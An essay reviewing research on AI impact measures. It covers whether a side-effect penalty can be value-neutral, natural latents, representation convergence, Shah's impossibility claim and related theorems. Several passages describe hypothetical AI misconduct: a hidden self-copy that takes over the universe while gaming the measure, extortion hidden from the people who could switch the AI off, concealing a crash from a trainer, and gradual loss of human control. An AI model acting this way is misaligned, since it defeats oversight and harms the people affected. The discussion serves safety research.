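Suppose a measure has a million equally weighted variables, of which ten concern human life and most of the rest describe the air. A plan that changes 10,000 air variables, perhaps by running a large fan, scores 10,000, while a plan that ends human life may score only 10. For the fan plan to score lower, the designer would have to give each human variable more than 1,000 times the weight of each air variable.

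Armstrong and Levinstein could reasonably reply that killing everyone would disturb far more than ten variables. The stock exchanges would stop, the cities would go dark and the air over them would change. A list with enough variables of this kind would give human extinction an enormous score. But that depends on which variables are on the list, and adding more does not by itself improve the selection. If a designer adds variables in proportion to the amount of physical detail there is to record, nearly all of the new ones will describe air, rock and water.

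Krakovna suggested that limited perception might help. An agent that cannot detect individual molecules will, like a person, treat two rooms as the same if they differ only in the positions of their molecules. But people also fail to notice some poisonous gases, so restricting an agent to human senses would hide changes that matter a great deal. Krakovna doubted that a measure can be both useful and value-agnostic because irrelevant factors are hard to filter out. The fan example does not show that such a measure is impossible, because there may be ways to choose weights without relying on what people want.

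Armstrong's note on side effects gives an example of weighting a change by how much power an AI would need to cause it, rather than by how much people care about it. Suppose the average surface temperature of Venus rises by one degree while an AI is working on a cure for cancer. People would happily accept this in exchange for a cure, so an AI that was trying to avoid harmful side effects should give it little weight. For a low-impact AI, however, Armstrong wants the temperature of Venus to count for more than almost anything on Earth, because only an immensely powerful AI could change it.

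### Why chaos makes this worse

The atmosphere is chaotic, so the fan's effects spread everywhere, well beyond 10,000 variables. Suppose a million yes-or-no variables record whether it rains in particular places on particular days next year. For simplicity, suppose also that each has an independent 50% chance of rain, and that the AI's slightest movement redraws them all at random. About 500,000 variables will then differ from the baseline whatever the AI does, and chance alone will typically move that total by about 500 in either direction. Changes to ten variables about human life would be too small to distinguish from this random variation.

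Removing the weather from the list would not be enough, because chaos affects people too. Naiff and Goel describe how lifting a finger could change the weather, which could delay a conception by a few seconds so that a genetically different person is born. Over several generations, almost any action might replace most of the people who would otherwise have been born. Tracking individuals gave the AI that cured cancer a reason not to kill anyone, but over a long enough period it would make nearly every plan look like a catastrophe.

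Armstrong and Levinstein respond by comparing predictions instead of outcomes. If the AI expects a 50% chance of rain in a town whether or not it runs the fan, the fan's impact on that variable is zero, even if the fan ends up causing rain. This removes most of the noise in the rain example.

Leaving out effects that an AI cannot predict does not remove the irrelevant ones that it can. In Naiff and Goel's example of the shifted planets, the AI can calculate the effect a billion years ahead. A better predictor will also foresee more of the small changes in air and heat close to its own machinery. Krakovna worried that an agent that is not penalized for unpredictable effects might cause them deliberately. A designer could limit the agent's ability to model the consequences of its actions, but she noted that this would make the agent less useful.

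### Whether the choice has to be a moral one

These arguments show that a designer cannot determine the size of an impact from the physical facts alone. Someone, or some procedure, must also choose a description and decide which differences count for more.

They do not prove that the choice must be moral, or even value-laden in Yudkowsky's sense. A pilot groups luggage by weight because of how aircraft fly, and needs no complicated information about human desires. A designer might likewise choose variables because existing instruments record them, because they help to predict other variables, or because a powerful AI could hardly avoid disturbing them. *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) takes a stronger position, that concepts have to merge with values that vary from one occasion to the next. The ugly duckling theorem requires only that some properties count for more than others,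 wherever the weights come from.

A list of variables chosen without moral considerations may still lead an impact measure to protect the wrong things. An AI that poisoned a single village would not change the temperature of Venus and might barely affect the Shanghai stock exchange. Tracking such variables could therefore miss many smaller harms, even if it reliably detected an AI before it took over the world.

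An AI would also need some way to tell a sensible description from a contrived one. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's schemes, an AI learns what low impact means on the assumption that a second AI is off, then must apply the idea when the second AI is on. It might learn the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which fits every case it has considered. Goodman invented the color "grue" to make a similar point. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue, so every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, covered both grue and the ugly duckling with a single theorem. Most people would dismiss grue and the rule about nuclear war as unnatural, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to define what makes them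 so.

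## Whether some variables are natural enough to need no value judgement

If some descriptions of the world are inherently better than others, a designer could use those without asking what anyone wants. The designer could exclude grue because it is contrived. The AI would try not to disturb natural variables, which very different observers would all pick out, such as the nitrogen and the population in the dispute about diamond mines. People would be safe because the AI could not seriously harm them without disturbing some of these variables.

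### A simple core, and what aliens would notice

In the Arbital entry on low impact, Yudkowsky hopes that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. He admits that nobody knows how to write this core down, and he finds relying on a system to learn it from examples much more nerve-racking than having a definition he could inspect.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, suggests limiting the AI's effect on every process large enough to be worth modelling, since this would also limit the damage to whatever people care about. The restriction to large processes is necessary because everything affects everything else a little. A one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, so counting affected particles would give every action the same enormous score.

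He adds a thought experiment about aliens who make decisions quite differently from us but also want to stop their machines from having big effects. It seems easy to imagine them arriving at a measure we would consider safe too. If so, the measure can't depend on human values, because the aliens don't have them.

This appeal to intuition is more convincing about some effects than others. Aliens watching Earth would surely notice if its cities went dark or its atmosphere doubled in mass, but they might not notice if everyone lost the freedom to choose their own work. They would also have to agree with us about how large each effect is. Aliens with bodies of stone might record the same events as we do but consider the mining much worse than the extinction.

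### Lewis on natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some properties are objectively more natural than others. In his view, a small number of properties are perfectly natural, and sharing them makes things really resemble one another. He expected physics to find these properties, and the usual examples are mass and electric charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the definition they need in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Philosophers call the contrived ones gerrymandered.

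This gives a principled reply to Watanabe, whose theorem depends on counting all properties equally. It also explains what is wrong with the property "Minnesotan", which applies to weather that is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. It is less helpful with the three clocks, because a clock is fast if it disagrees with the correct time, and that seems about as natural a property as disagreeing with the kitchen clock.

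The bigger difficulty for an impact measure is that Lewis's ranking starts from physics. Defining a living person in terms of particles would take vastly longer than defining a nitrogen atom. If the designer weighted variables by their naturalness, an atom's position would count for more than whether somebody was alive. The designer could instead use naturalness only to decide which variables to include, but a standard lenient enough to include people would also include nearly everything simpler, such as every rock and puddle.

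### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define naturalness by what observers can learn from different parts of the world. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Take two small regions of the gas, well apart, and call their detailed states X₁ and X₂. The temperature Λ is a natural latent because it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

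- Mediation: given the temperature, the regions are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one region by studying the molecules in the other.
- Redundancy: either region is enough to work out the temperature, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A weaker form of redundancy requires only that observers can recover the latent when any one part is missing. If someone rolls a loaded die 1,000 times, any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of its bias, but a single roll reveals little about it. Wentworth and Lorell satisfy the strict condition by grouping the first 500 rolls into one part and the last 500 into another.

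Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with completely different latents. Each agent's latents must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

Bob's latent explains the connection between the two parts, so it must contain anything that can be learned from either part alone. Conversely, Bob could use the complete state of X₁ as his latent, or the complete state of X₂. Alice's latent is a function of both of these only if she could determine it from either part alone.

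This result is the closest thing anyone has to a proof of the argument about aliens. An alien who predicts the gas as well as we do must have the temperature somewhere in its model, even if it has no word for it. The result also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

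### What the theorem leaves open

Alice and Bob must agree beforehand on how to divide the world into parts, and that division affects which facts about the clocks are natural latents. Suppose two people photograph the hall clock at noon. Either photograph shows whether the clock is fast, and once you know that, the remaining details of the two photographs are unrelated. The state of the hall clock is therefore a natural latent, while "the hall clock disagrees with the kitchen clock" isn't, because neither photograph shows the kitchen clock. This favors recording the clocks separately. But if each photograph shows both clocks, the natural latent is the state of the pair. "Hall clock fast, kitchen clock right" and "hall clock fast, clocks disagree" describe that state equally well, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

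The theorem also guarantees only that two natural latents contain the same information, not that they measure change on the same scale. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the temperature of a gas is a natural variable, but Alice records the temperature itself and Bob records its reciprocal, which physicists often find more convenient. One plan heats the gas from 100 to 200 kelvin, and another heats it from 200 to 400. Alice gets changes of 100 and 200, so she concludes that the second plan has the larger impact. Bob gets changes of 0.005 and 0.0025, so he concludes that the first does.

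Real agents will rarely make identical predictions, and *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* warns that arguably small differences can make the theorems fail badly. The agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, but not if the relevant experiment were a catastrophe.

Strict redundancy is also hard to satisfy. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a bathroom in which the temperature determines both whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone has goosebumps. Neither clue reveals the exact temperature. If goosebumps and fogging start at the same temperature, each clue reveals only whether the room is below it. So the variable that counts as natural may be much coarser than the one people had in mind.

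That article claimed in 2025 that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, a strict one exists with a comparable error, but its proof contained an invalid step. A machine-checked proof followed in August 2026. It allowed the error to grow by a factor of 1,771, which others soon reduced to 96. Even at 96, an error of 0.01 bits could become 0.96 bits, nearly all the information in a yes-or-no variable. The mathematics is therefore sound but does not yet guarantee much about everyday variables. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that cars, trees and most other things we have words for will need structures built from several latents.

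### Whether separately trained models find the same variables

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts converge in practice even where no theorem guarantees it. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already divide up the world much as their parents do. Artificial neural networks now provide a good deal of evidence as well. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable models come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learned from different data.

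Researchers test this by giving two models the same inputs. Each model turns an input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and the researchers compare the two arrangements of points. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that larger networks get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. The paper corrects for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, which removes most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement. The models still overlap substantially in which inputs are close neighbours, even across different types of data, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

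The answer therefore depends on the measure used. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that three common measures of overall geometry largely lost their upward trend with model size after the correction, while three measures based on neighbours kept it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to.

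An impact measure needs the distances between states, and these do not converge across models. Suppose that in two models the nearest neighbour of a tidy room is the room with a broken vase, and the next nearest is the room with a burnt carpet. The distances are 1 and 2 in the first model, and 1 and 50 in the second. If the deviation measure uses these distances, the penalty for burning the carpet is 25 times higher in the second model, although both models represent the same damage.

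Other experiments look for individual variables. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any time. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared dictionaries whose training differed only in its random starting values, pairing their features to make the average match as close as possible. For Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, the two dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. The share was higher for smaller models.

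*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) is more encouraging. It used representations of 90 million texts from 13 datasets and trained separate dictionaries on different datasets. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 25% and 57% of their features, counting a match only if neither feature had a rival candidate. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the main directions of variation, never exceeded 15%. The matching rules differ, so the rise from 30% to 57% is not evidence of progress, but the comparison with principal component analysis does suggest that the dictionaries pick up something real.

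The highest figures come from *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), in which several language models shared one dictionary of 32,768 features. The shared dictionary was 93.8% to 98.8% as useful as dictionaries trained for each model separately. But adapters first translated each model's activity into a common space, so the result shows that the models' contents can be translated, not that the models would yield the same variables without that translation. This is consistent with the low overlap between dictionaries, because two lists can carry much the same information and still share few entries, like the two ways of recording the clocks.

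None of these models is much like an alien, because they learned mostly from text and pictures that people made, which reflect what interests people. Two models might share a feature for weddings because people care about weddings, not because any observer of the universe would have noticed them. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists some possible causes of convergence that don't depend on human interests. For instance, training may favor simple representations, and few representations may be able to serve many tasks at once. The paper also says that the extent of convergence is unclear. A better test of the argument about aliens would use systems that learned only from physical measurements.

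### What gets onto the list

The concentration of nitrogen in air fits Wentworth and Lorell's standard well, because samples from Dhaka and Oslo give nearly the same value and either is enough to find it. Population fits less well, because counting the people in one country doesn't reveal how many live in the others. But tax records and food sales are separate evidence of the same total, and almost any street shows that humanity exists. A list of natural variables would therefore probably include the ones the critic wanted an AI to be careful about.

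A measure that protected every natural latent would cover much more than the things people value. It would include cloud cover, which can be inferred from any of several neighbouring weather stations, and the heat flowing out of a data centre, which can be inferred from any part of a warm wall. The temperature of a gas is the clearest example of a natural latent, but hardly anyone cares about it if the container is in an empty shed.

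A measure that protected only natural variables would miss some of what people prize. No instrument could distinguish a wedding ring from an exact replica, but the widow who owns the ring cares which one she has. A memory that someone has never shared leaves little trace in the rest of the world, so an AI could erase it and change almost nothing that others could detect. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* replies to this kind of worry that human values are about latents in human minds, such as friends and trees, rather than about quantum fields. That is plausible, and it may help an AI to understand what people mean by a friend, but it does not show that every such latent is natural or give a reason to protect friends more than clouds.

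Purposes also affect which categories are useful. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Daniel Filan asked about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth answered that whales are on the edge of both the fish and mammal categories. He said it is more useful to group them with fish when studying their body shape, and with mammals when studying their genes and metabolism. He also allowed that some human concepts may not match any natural boundary. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that people on different continents form similar concepts, but that the boundaries of concepts have kept moving as knowledge has grown.

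Even a perfect list of natural variables would not settle which changes to permit. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the color of a bicycle, which anyone can tell from any small patch of a photograph. Color is just as natural a variable for a car. The AI asked to paint all cars pink must therefore change a natural variable on every car, and it will change another natural variable when the owners notice. Naturalness does not distinguish the color the AI was asked to change from the eyesight it should leave alone.

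### Equal caution about everything natural

A defender could reply that the designer doesn't need to rank the variables, because the AI should be equally careful about all of them, including clouds. On this view, the AI would protect people along with everything else, without favoring anyone's interests.

Being equally cautious about every variable requires a common unit, since degrees can't be added to people. One neutral choice is to divide each change by how much the variable normally varies. Nitrogen levels are so stable that doubling them would count as a huge change, while a room's temperature goes up and down every day. This unit requires no information about what people want, and in this case it gives a sensible answer.

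It does worse on a mining site. Suppose a village has 200 inhabitants and its population usually differs from the forecast by 5. The death of everyone there scores 40. A nearby boulder normally shifts by a millimetre a year, so moving it ten metres scores 10,000. The designer can still protect the village by forbidding any change that scores above, say, 30, but then the AI may not move the boulder more than three centimetres, and it can't dig a mine. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem when he required a safe impact measure to produce few enough false alarms that some strategies still count as low impact.

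A cautious AI also might not keep still. If its movements disturb the clouds, it has a reason to control the clouds. Arbital describes an AI that sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather, and another that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as it would have been otherwise.

The designer could instead restrict the list to variables that describe the whole planet, such as the composition of the atmosphere and the total population. An AI could then move boulders, cool buildings and dig small mines while staying far below the limit. If forecasts of world population are typically off by 10 million, human extinction would score 800. Choosing planetary variables takes some judgement about where disasters would show up, but hardly enough knowledge of human wishes to make the list value-laden. This seems the most defensible form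 of the proposal, although the death of the whole village would now score only 0.00002.

It still has trouble with large tasks. A cancer cure that saves ten million people a year would add roughly 100 million to the population after ten years, which scores 10. A war that killed 100 million people would also score 10. Tracking individuals doesn't distinguish the cure from the war, because about 100 million individuals are affected either way. To allow the cure and forbid the war, the designer has to tell the AI that people want to go on living.

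## The claim that no measure can be neutral, safe and useful at once

The cancer cure and the war received the same score because the measure counted people without any information about what they want. In 2018 Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the paper about the robot in Alice's room, made a much more general claim. He believed that no impact measure could meet three conditions together:

- It does not depend on anyone's values.
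- It prevents every catastrophic plan.
- It still lets the AI do useful things.

The claim covers every possible impact measure. Shah said that he had not proven it and that his argument was not strong enough for everyone to mostly believe it. When challenged, he restated it as a demand that anyone proposing an impact measure explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. In a March 2019 passage, reproduced in the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, he wrote only that the three conditions are hard to combine. He expected a strong trade-off between neutrality and safety on one side and usefulness on the other, which he thought researchers had neglected.

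An agent can easily be neutral and useful, since an agent with no penalty is both. An agent with a complete and accurate account of what people want could be safe and useful. Shah's first example shows that an agent can also easily be neutral and safe.

### A penalty on everything except inaction

Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point from its task and earns 0 by doing nothing. An impact measure subtracts 2 points for any action and none for inaction. Acting then scores at most −1, so the agent never acts. The measure contains no information about what people want and prevents every catastrophe the agent could cause by acting, but it makes the agent useless.

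Shah used this example to criticize a 2018 list of requirements for impact measures by Alex Turner, who also developed AUP. The list did not explicitly require that the agent be able to accomplish anything. Even if a designer added a more sensible measure on top of the 2 points, so that bigger changes were penalized more, the agent would still do nothing. Turner replied that the list did exclude the constant penalty, because it required a measure to express a natural concept. Shah answered that regarding every departure from inaction as an impact seems natural enough.

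Lowering the constant to 0.5 does not solve the problem, because the agent then carries out any plan worth more than half a point, whether harmless or catastrophic. A useful measure has to give those plans different penalties. Shah therefore proposed a further requirement, that the measure alone should rule out every scenario of human extinction while still letting AI do most of what people already used it for. He considered this a weak requirement, but doubted that a measure could meet it without any knowledge of values.

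### AlphaGo as a catastrophe

Shah's second example concerns AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. If people had cared enormously about remaining superior to machines at games, AlphaGo's victory would have been a catastrophe, even though the program did little more than choose moves and heat some processors. Shah asked how an impact measure could account for this without knowing anything about values.

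His argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A neutral measure gives an action the same penalty whatever people value.
2. For at least one action, some possible people would consider the result a disaster, while others would consider it the whole point of the task.
3. If the penalty is high enough to prevent the action, the agent is useless to the second group. If the penalty is any lower, the agent is unsafe for the first.

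Suppose AlphaGo earns 1 point for winning. It plays if the impact penalty for playing is 0.01, but not if it is 1.01. No single penalty makes it play for people who would enjoy the match and refuse for people who would be devastated.

This argument shows that no neutral measure is both safe and useful for every set of values people might have had. A designer needs only a measure that works for people as they are. One could likewise argue that no food is safe and nourishing for every conceivable animal, but some foods are still safe and nourishing for people.

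Someone would still have to check that the measure suits people, which takes some information about their values, though perhaps not much. A designer who picks the best of 1,000 neutral measures by looking at how each one treats people adds at most 10 bits of information, which is hardly enough to make the choice value-laden in Yudkowsky's sense. Shah's first condition is stricter because it allows no dependence on values.

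The first step also has a gap, because people are part of the world and what they do depends on what they value. Suppose a measure penalizes an agent for changing the probability that people will switch it off. If people were desperate never to lose at Go, they would unplug AlphaGo as soon as they learned what it was about to do. In our world they would let it play. The same formula would therefore give the match a high penalty in their world and a low one in ours, even though it contains no information about Go.

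Turner expected AUP to have an effect of this kind. Shah welcomed it, but said that if the effect turned out to be strong, he would consider AUP a form of value learning. Turner replied that the measure is still value-agnostic, because the effect works without anyone giving the agent information about values. But the protection is limited, since people switch off only what they notice and object to in time. Shah also said that it would not let an AI stop an asteroid from wiping out humanity, even if the AI knew that people wanted it to.

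### Whether real catastrophes resemble losing at Go

Turner's main reply was that human goals differ from the imaginary goal of never losing at Go. An AI can beat people at a game and still leave them able to beat it later, for instance by shutting it off. Real catastrophes, unlike more benign events, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. Turner thought the measure succeeds if people can recover from whatever the agent does.

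A good reply to the second step of the argument is that extinction is a disaster for Go players, farmers and almost everyone else, so a measure may be able to prevent it without information about people's goals. A few people might welcome extinction, but a designer can reasonably ignore them.

Turner also pointed out that nobody had yet described a terrible outcome with a low objective impact. He thought researchers had found impact measures so difficult partly because they wrongly believed impossibility claims like Shah's. He warned that it is often hard to tell whether something can't be done or whether nobody currently sees how to do it.

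Shah said that a failure to think of counterexamples was unlikely to change his mind, because he had usually tried to think of some himself. But he suggested designing a robot to care for elderly people as a test task. He tentatively predicted that AUP would either prevent an AI from doing this or allow some plan that led to a catastrophe. One of his reasons was that the robot's design might help people build a much more dangerous AI.

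Turner was right that Shah's claim needs more than a few examples. But anyone who relies on an impact measure to restrain a very capable AI also makes a universal claim, that no catastrophic plan will receive a low penalty. Not knowing of a counterexample is weak evidence for that claim too.

Another participant tried to describe a catastrophe that would count as low impact. In this example, an AI hides a copy of itself on the internet, and the copy takes over the universe while keeping the measured impact at zero. The copy takes only resources that would otherwise go to waste, such as the output of distant stars. Turner replied that AUP would penalize creating the copy, because doing so would change what agents could achieve. The participant answered that the copy could cancel out any such change. The example shows how a capable agent might exploit a formula, but it has little to do with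 neutrality, because an agent could exploit an imperfect account of human values in much the same way.

### Deliberate suffering and gradual loss of control

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested that people may have a real goal that resembles never losing at Go, such as never causing extreme suffering, including in simulated minds. An AI could torture someone for an hour and then stop, leaving humanity as able as before to pursue almost any other goal. Dai was particularly worried that an AI might cause or threaten such suffering to extort something from people.

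Turner doubted that people hold this goal in an absolute form. He argued that extreme suffering has already happened, and that people want as little more of it as possible but do not regard the universe as permanently ruined. He accepted that AUP would do nothing about suffering in simulations inside the AI's own reasoning, which he considered a separate problem. He expected AUP to discourage extortion, because the victims would want to switch the AI off. Dai replied that the AI might extort a different group of people and force them to keep the extortion secret from anyone who could switch the AI off. He also thought causing extreme suffering might require very little physical activity, so it could be the lowest-impact way to achieve some goals.

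Turner then said that preventing temporary harms would be a bonus, but was not the main purpose of an impact measure. This is a significant concession, because Shah's second condition was that the measure prevent every catastrophic plan, and Turner was defending a measure that prevents irreversible ones. Many people would call the torture of a thousand prisoners a catastrophe even if everyone else's prospects were unaffected. A designer who decides that preventing such torture is outside the measure's purpose has made a value judgement.

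Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, raised a different problem. He wanted AI systems to help people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of AI itself. He thought a bad outcome would most likely come gradually, perhaps over months or years, rather than through a single dramatic act. AI would make the world change faster and become more complex until people had to rely on it for everything and could no longer choose their own future. He asked in what sense such an outcome involves more objective impact than the help people wanted.

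Suppose two AI advisers each help a government rewrite a thousand regulations. Officials who work with the first understand the new rules and could change them again, but those who work with the second can't do anything without it. A measure that counts changed regulations gives both advisers the same penalty. This case is harder to dismiss than AlphaGo because it doesn't require anyone to have unusual values.

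Turner replied that an impact measure would at least limit how far each agent could push the world in any direction. He hoped for a measure that would keep the combined impact of several agents within the sum of their individual allowances. But a million agents with small allowances could still transform a country. Reducing the allowances would hold back the good adviser as well as the bad one, which is the trade-off Shah expected. A better measure would have to detect that the officials had lost control. It might not need information about what they wanted to do with that control, so Christiano's case does not prove that the measure must contain their values.

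### Krakovna's verdict

Krakovna shared Shah's doubt that a measure can be both neutral and useful, because of air currents and other irrelevant factors. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, she predicted in 2019 that if researchers could not solve this problem and related problems with chaos, measures would penalize low-impact and high-impact actions alike. Making an agent safer would then make it much less capable. She recommended testing impact measures in more complicated environments, such as Atari games, to find out how serious the problem was.

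By her 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna considered a neutral and useful measure "probably not possible", although she did not think neutrality mattered much in itself. She mentioned an example from Armstrong in which a robot would knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool as it moved. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they may if it is special in some way. Krakovna was not sure how much she liked the example. It works best if the water is special only to its owner, perhaps because a priest has blessed it. If the water were chemically different, a neutral measure would detect the difference but not whether anyone minded the spill.

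The spilled bucket example supports the claim that a neutral measure cannot avoid every harmful side effect. But a spilled bucket is not a catastrophe, and Shah's second condition requires only that the measure prevent catastrophic plans. Dai made a similar distinction in 2019. He thought AUP aimed only to avoid catastrophic side effects, so an AI with no other safeguard could not be used safely for ordinary goals such as inventing a better widget. It might still be worth using to reduce the risk of human extinction, where people could accept some lesser harms. On this view, even if a neutral measure prevented every catastrophe, the AI would be useful only for a narrow range of work.

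Filan was also pessimistic, but less certain than Krakovna. In the same discussion, he suspected that a measure would have to describe the world in almost the same way people do when judging how good it is. This might need as much human input as value learning, in which case a designer could use value learning instead. He called this more of an impression than a belief, and could not quite convince himself that no good method existed.

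### Turner's "choose two"

Turner later suggested, with low confidence, that designers might have to choose two of the following: large effects, no ontology, and few or no assumptions about values. An ontology here is the set of objects and quantities the agent uses to describe the world, and "no ontology" means the designer doesn't have to specify one in advance. Turner thought AUP could produce small good effects without an ontology or information about human values. He also thought an agent with a suitable ontology could produce large good effects and avoid catastrophes without assuming much about what people prefer.

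This is more optimistic than Shah's claim, because it allows for a powerful and safe agent that knows little about values. But a value judgement could enter through the ontology. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* wrote that relative reachability showed how value-laden an ontology must be for a statistical measure on states to be meaningful. A designer who leaves out individual air molecules because nobody cares about them has given the agent information about human values. Using only natural variables would avoid this, but the agent might then have to protect every boulder.

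Another researcher said he would be surprised if Turner's second combination were possible. He wanted to distinguish acceptable failures from unacceptable ones, and could not see how to do so without inferring what people value. The trainer of a self-driving car, for example, might accept the risk of a tragic crash but not a car that deliberately conceals one. Turner answered that such claims need a higher standard of evidence, because there may be another way to get the desired behaviour. A rule against deceiving the trainer would cover the concealed crash, for instance, although somebody would have to decide that deception matters.

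### How much information a safe objective needs

Shah's claim was informal, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result. They consider an agent that knows its environment and pursues a fixed objective, which gives every possible outcome a score. They ask how much information about the designer's preferences the objective must contain for the agent to avoid catastrophe. Under their assumptions, the amount is at least

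(1/p) × D(V, v)

Here V is the value below which the result counts as catastrophic, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and v is slightly more than the average value the agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, is p.

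The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach the good outcome the designer had in mind, so the designer must provide enough information to identify good alternatives. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the designer's preferences.

A neutral objective contains no such information, so under these assumptions it cannot be safe for such a capable agent to pursue. This resembles Shah's claim but does not cover the constant penalty on action, because the theorem concerns objectives that score only outcomes. It also leaves open how hard this requirement is to meet. In my example, 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect the real amount to be prohibitive. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding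 agent might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes, but these figures are illustrations, not measurements.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude much of what makes impact measures attractive. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that the present world is good is no evidence that the same world with one vase moved is good too. An impact measure relies on such worlds being about equally good. A second theorem lets outcomes within a group share the same value, but still assumes that the groups' values are independent.

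The objective must also be fixed using only the information about the environment that the designer's preferences reveal. A measure with an inaction baseline violates this assumption, because the baseline depends on the environment. This could make a large difference, since the state of the world, like Alice's room, contains information about what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives three reasons: people have already changed their surroundings to suit themselves, they continue to do so, and they evolved to want things that Earth provides, such as oxygen. An agent that stays close to the baseline may therefore protect what people value without the designer having to describe it.

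The same paper defines a catastrophe as the loss of these benefits. It measures the loss on a scale between the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent and the value of a very simple sequence of events unrelated to human preferences. In a small simulated world, the first value is about 7.8 and the second is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the benefit. Breaking a vase reduces the value only slightly. On this definition, AlphaGo's victory would be a severe catastrophe only for people to whom not losing at Go made up much of the value of their world. The definition uses the designer's preferences throughout, but a rule can prevent catastrophes without containing that definition.

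*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also contains a more hopeful theorem. Suppose the agent is penalized for departing from default behaviour that was chosen without knowledge of the particular environment or the designer's particular preferences. Then, under a mild condition and with a strong enough penalty, some objective containing only a tiny amount of information about those preferences does better on average than the default. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement. The penalty applies to changes in the agent's behaviour instead of changes in the world, so the theorem is not about impact measures as such. Still, it suggests that safety and some usefulness may require very little information about values, as long as people do not ask the agent to do too much.

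*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result about corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It shows that no single numerical reward can satisfy five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. The paper proposes several separate rewards instead, with the safety rewards taking strict priority over the task reward. The proof concerns the use of a single reward and doesn't show that the safety rewards must contain human values.

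*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a safety guarantee for an agent that stops pursuing its own plans when its expected reward falls too low. The guarantee covers catastrophes only if the mentors whose policies the agent can use would never cause one. The designer can therefore rely on the mentors' judgement instead of listing things to protect, but has to choose mentors who know what people would consider a catastrophe.

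## Measures that protect options instead of variables

A designer who counts changed variables has to decide which variables to count. In 2018 researchers proposed two measures, relative reachability and AUP, that are based on options instead. Under these measures, a broken vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it any more, so the designer doesn't have to mention vases.

### States that remain within reach

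The reachability of a state measures how easily the agent can get there, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent needs n steps, the reachability is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor of 1 or slightly less. If γ is 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95. If γ is 1, distance makes no difference, so any state the agent is sure to reach if it tries scores 1, and any state it can never reach scores 0.

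The simplest penalty of this kind is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues rejected it because a single irreversible step makes the penalty as large as it can be, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here R(s; y) is the reachability of state y from the actual state s, R(b; y) is its reachability from the baseline b, and the sum runs over all N states. Because of the max, the penalty counts only losses in reachability, and gains do not offset them.

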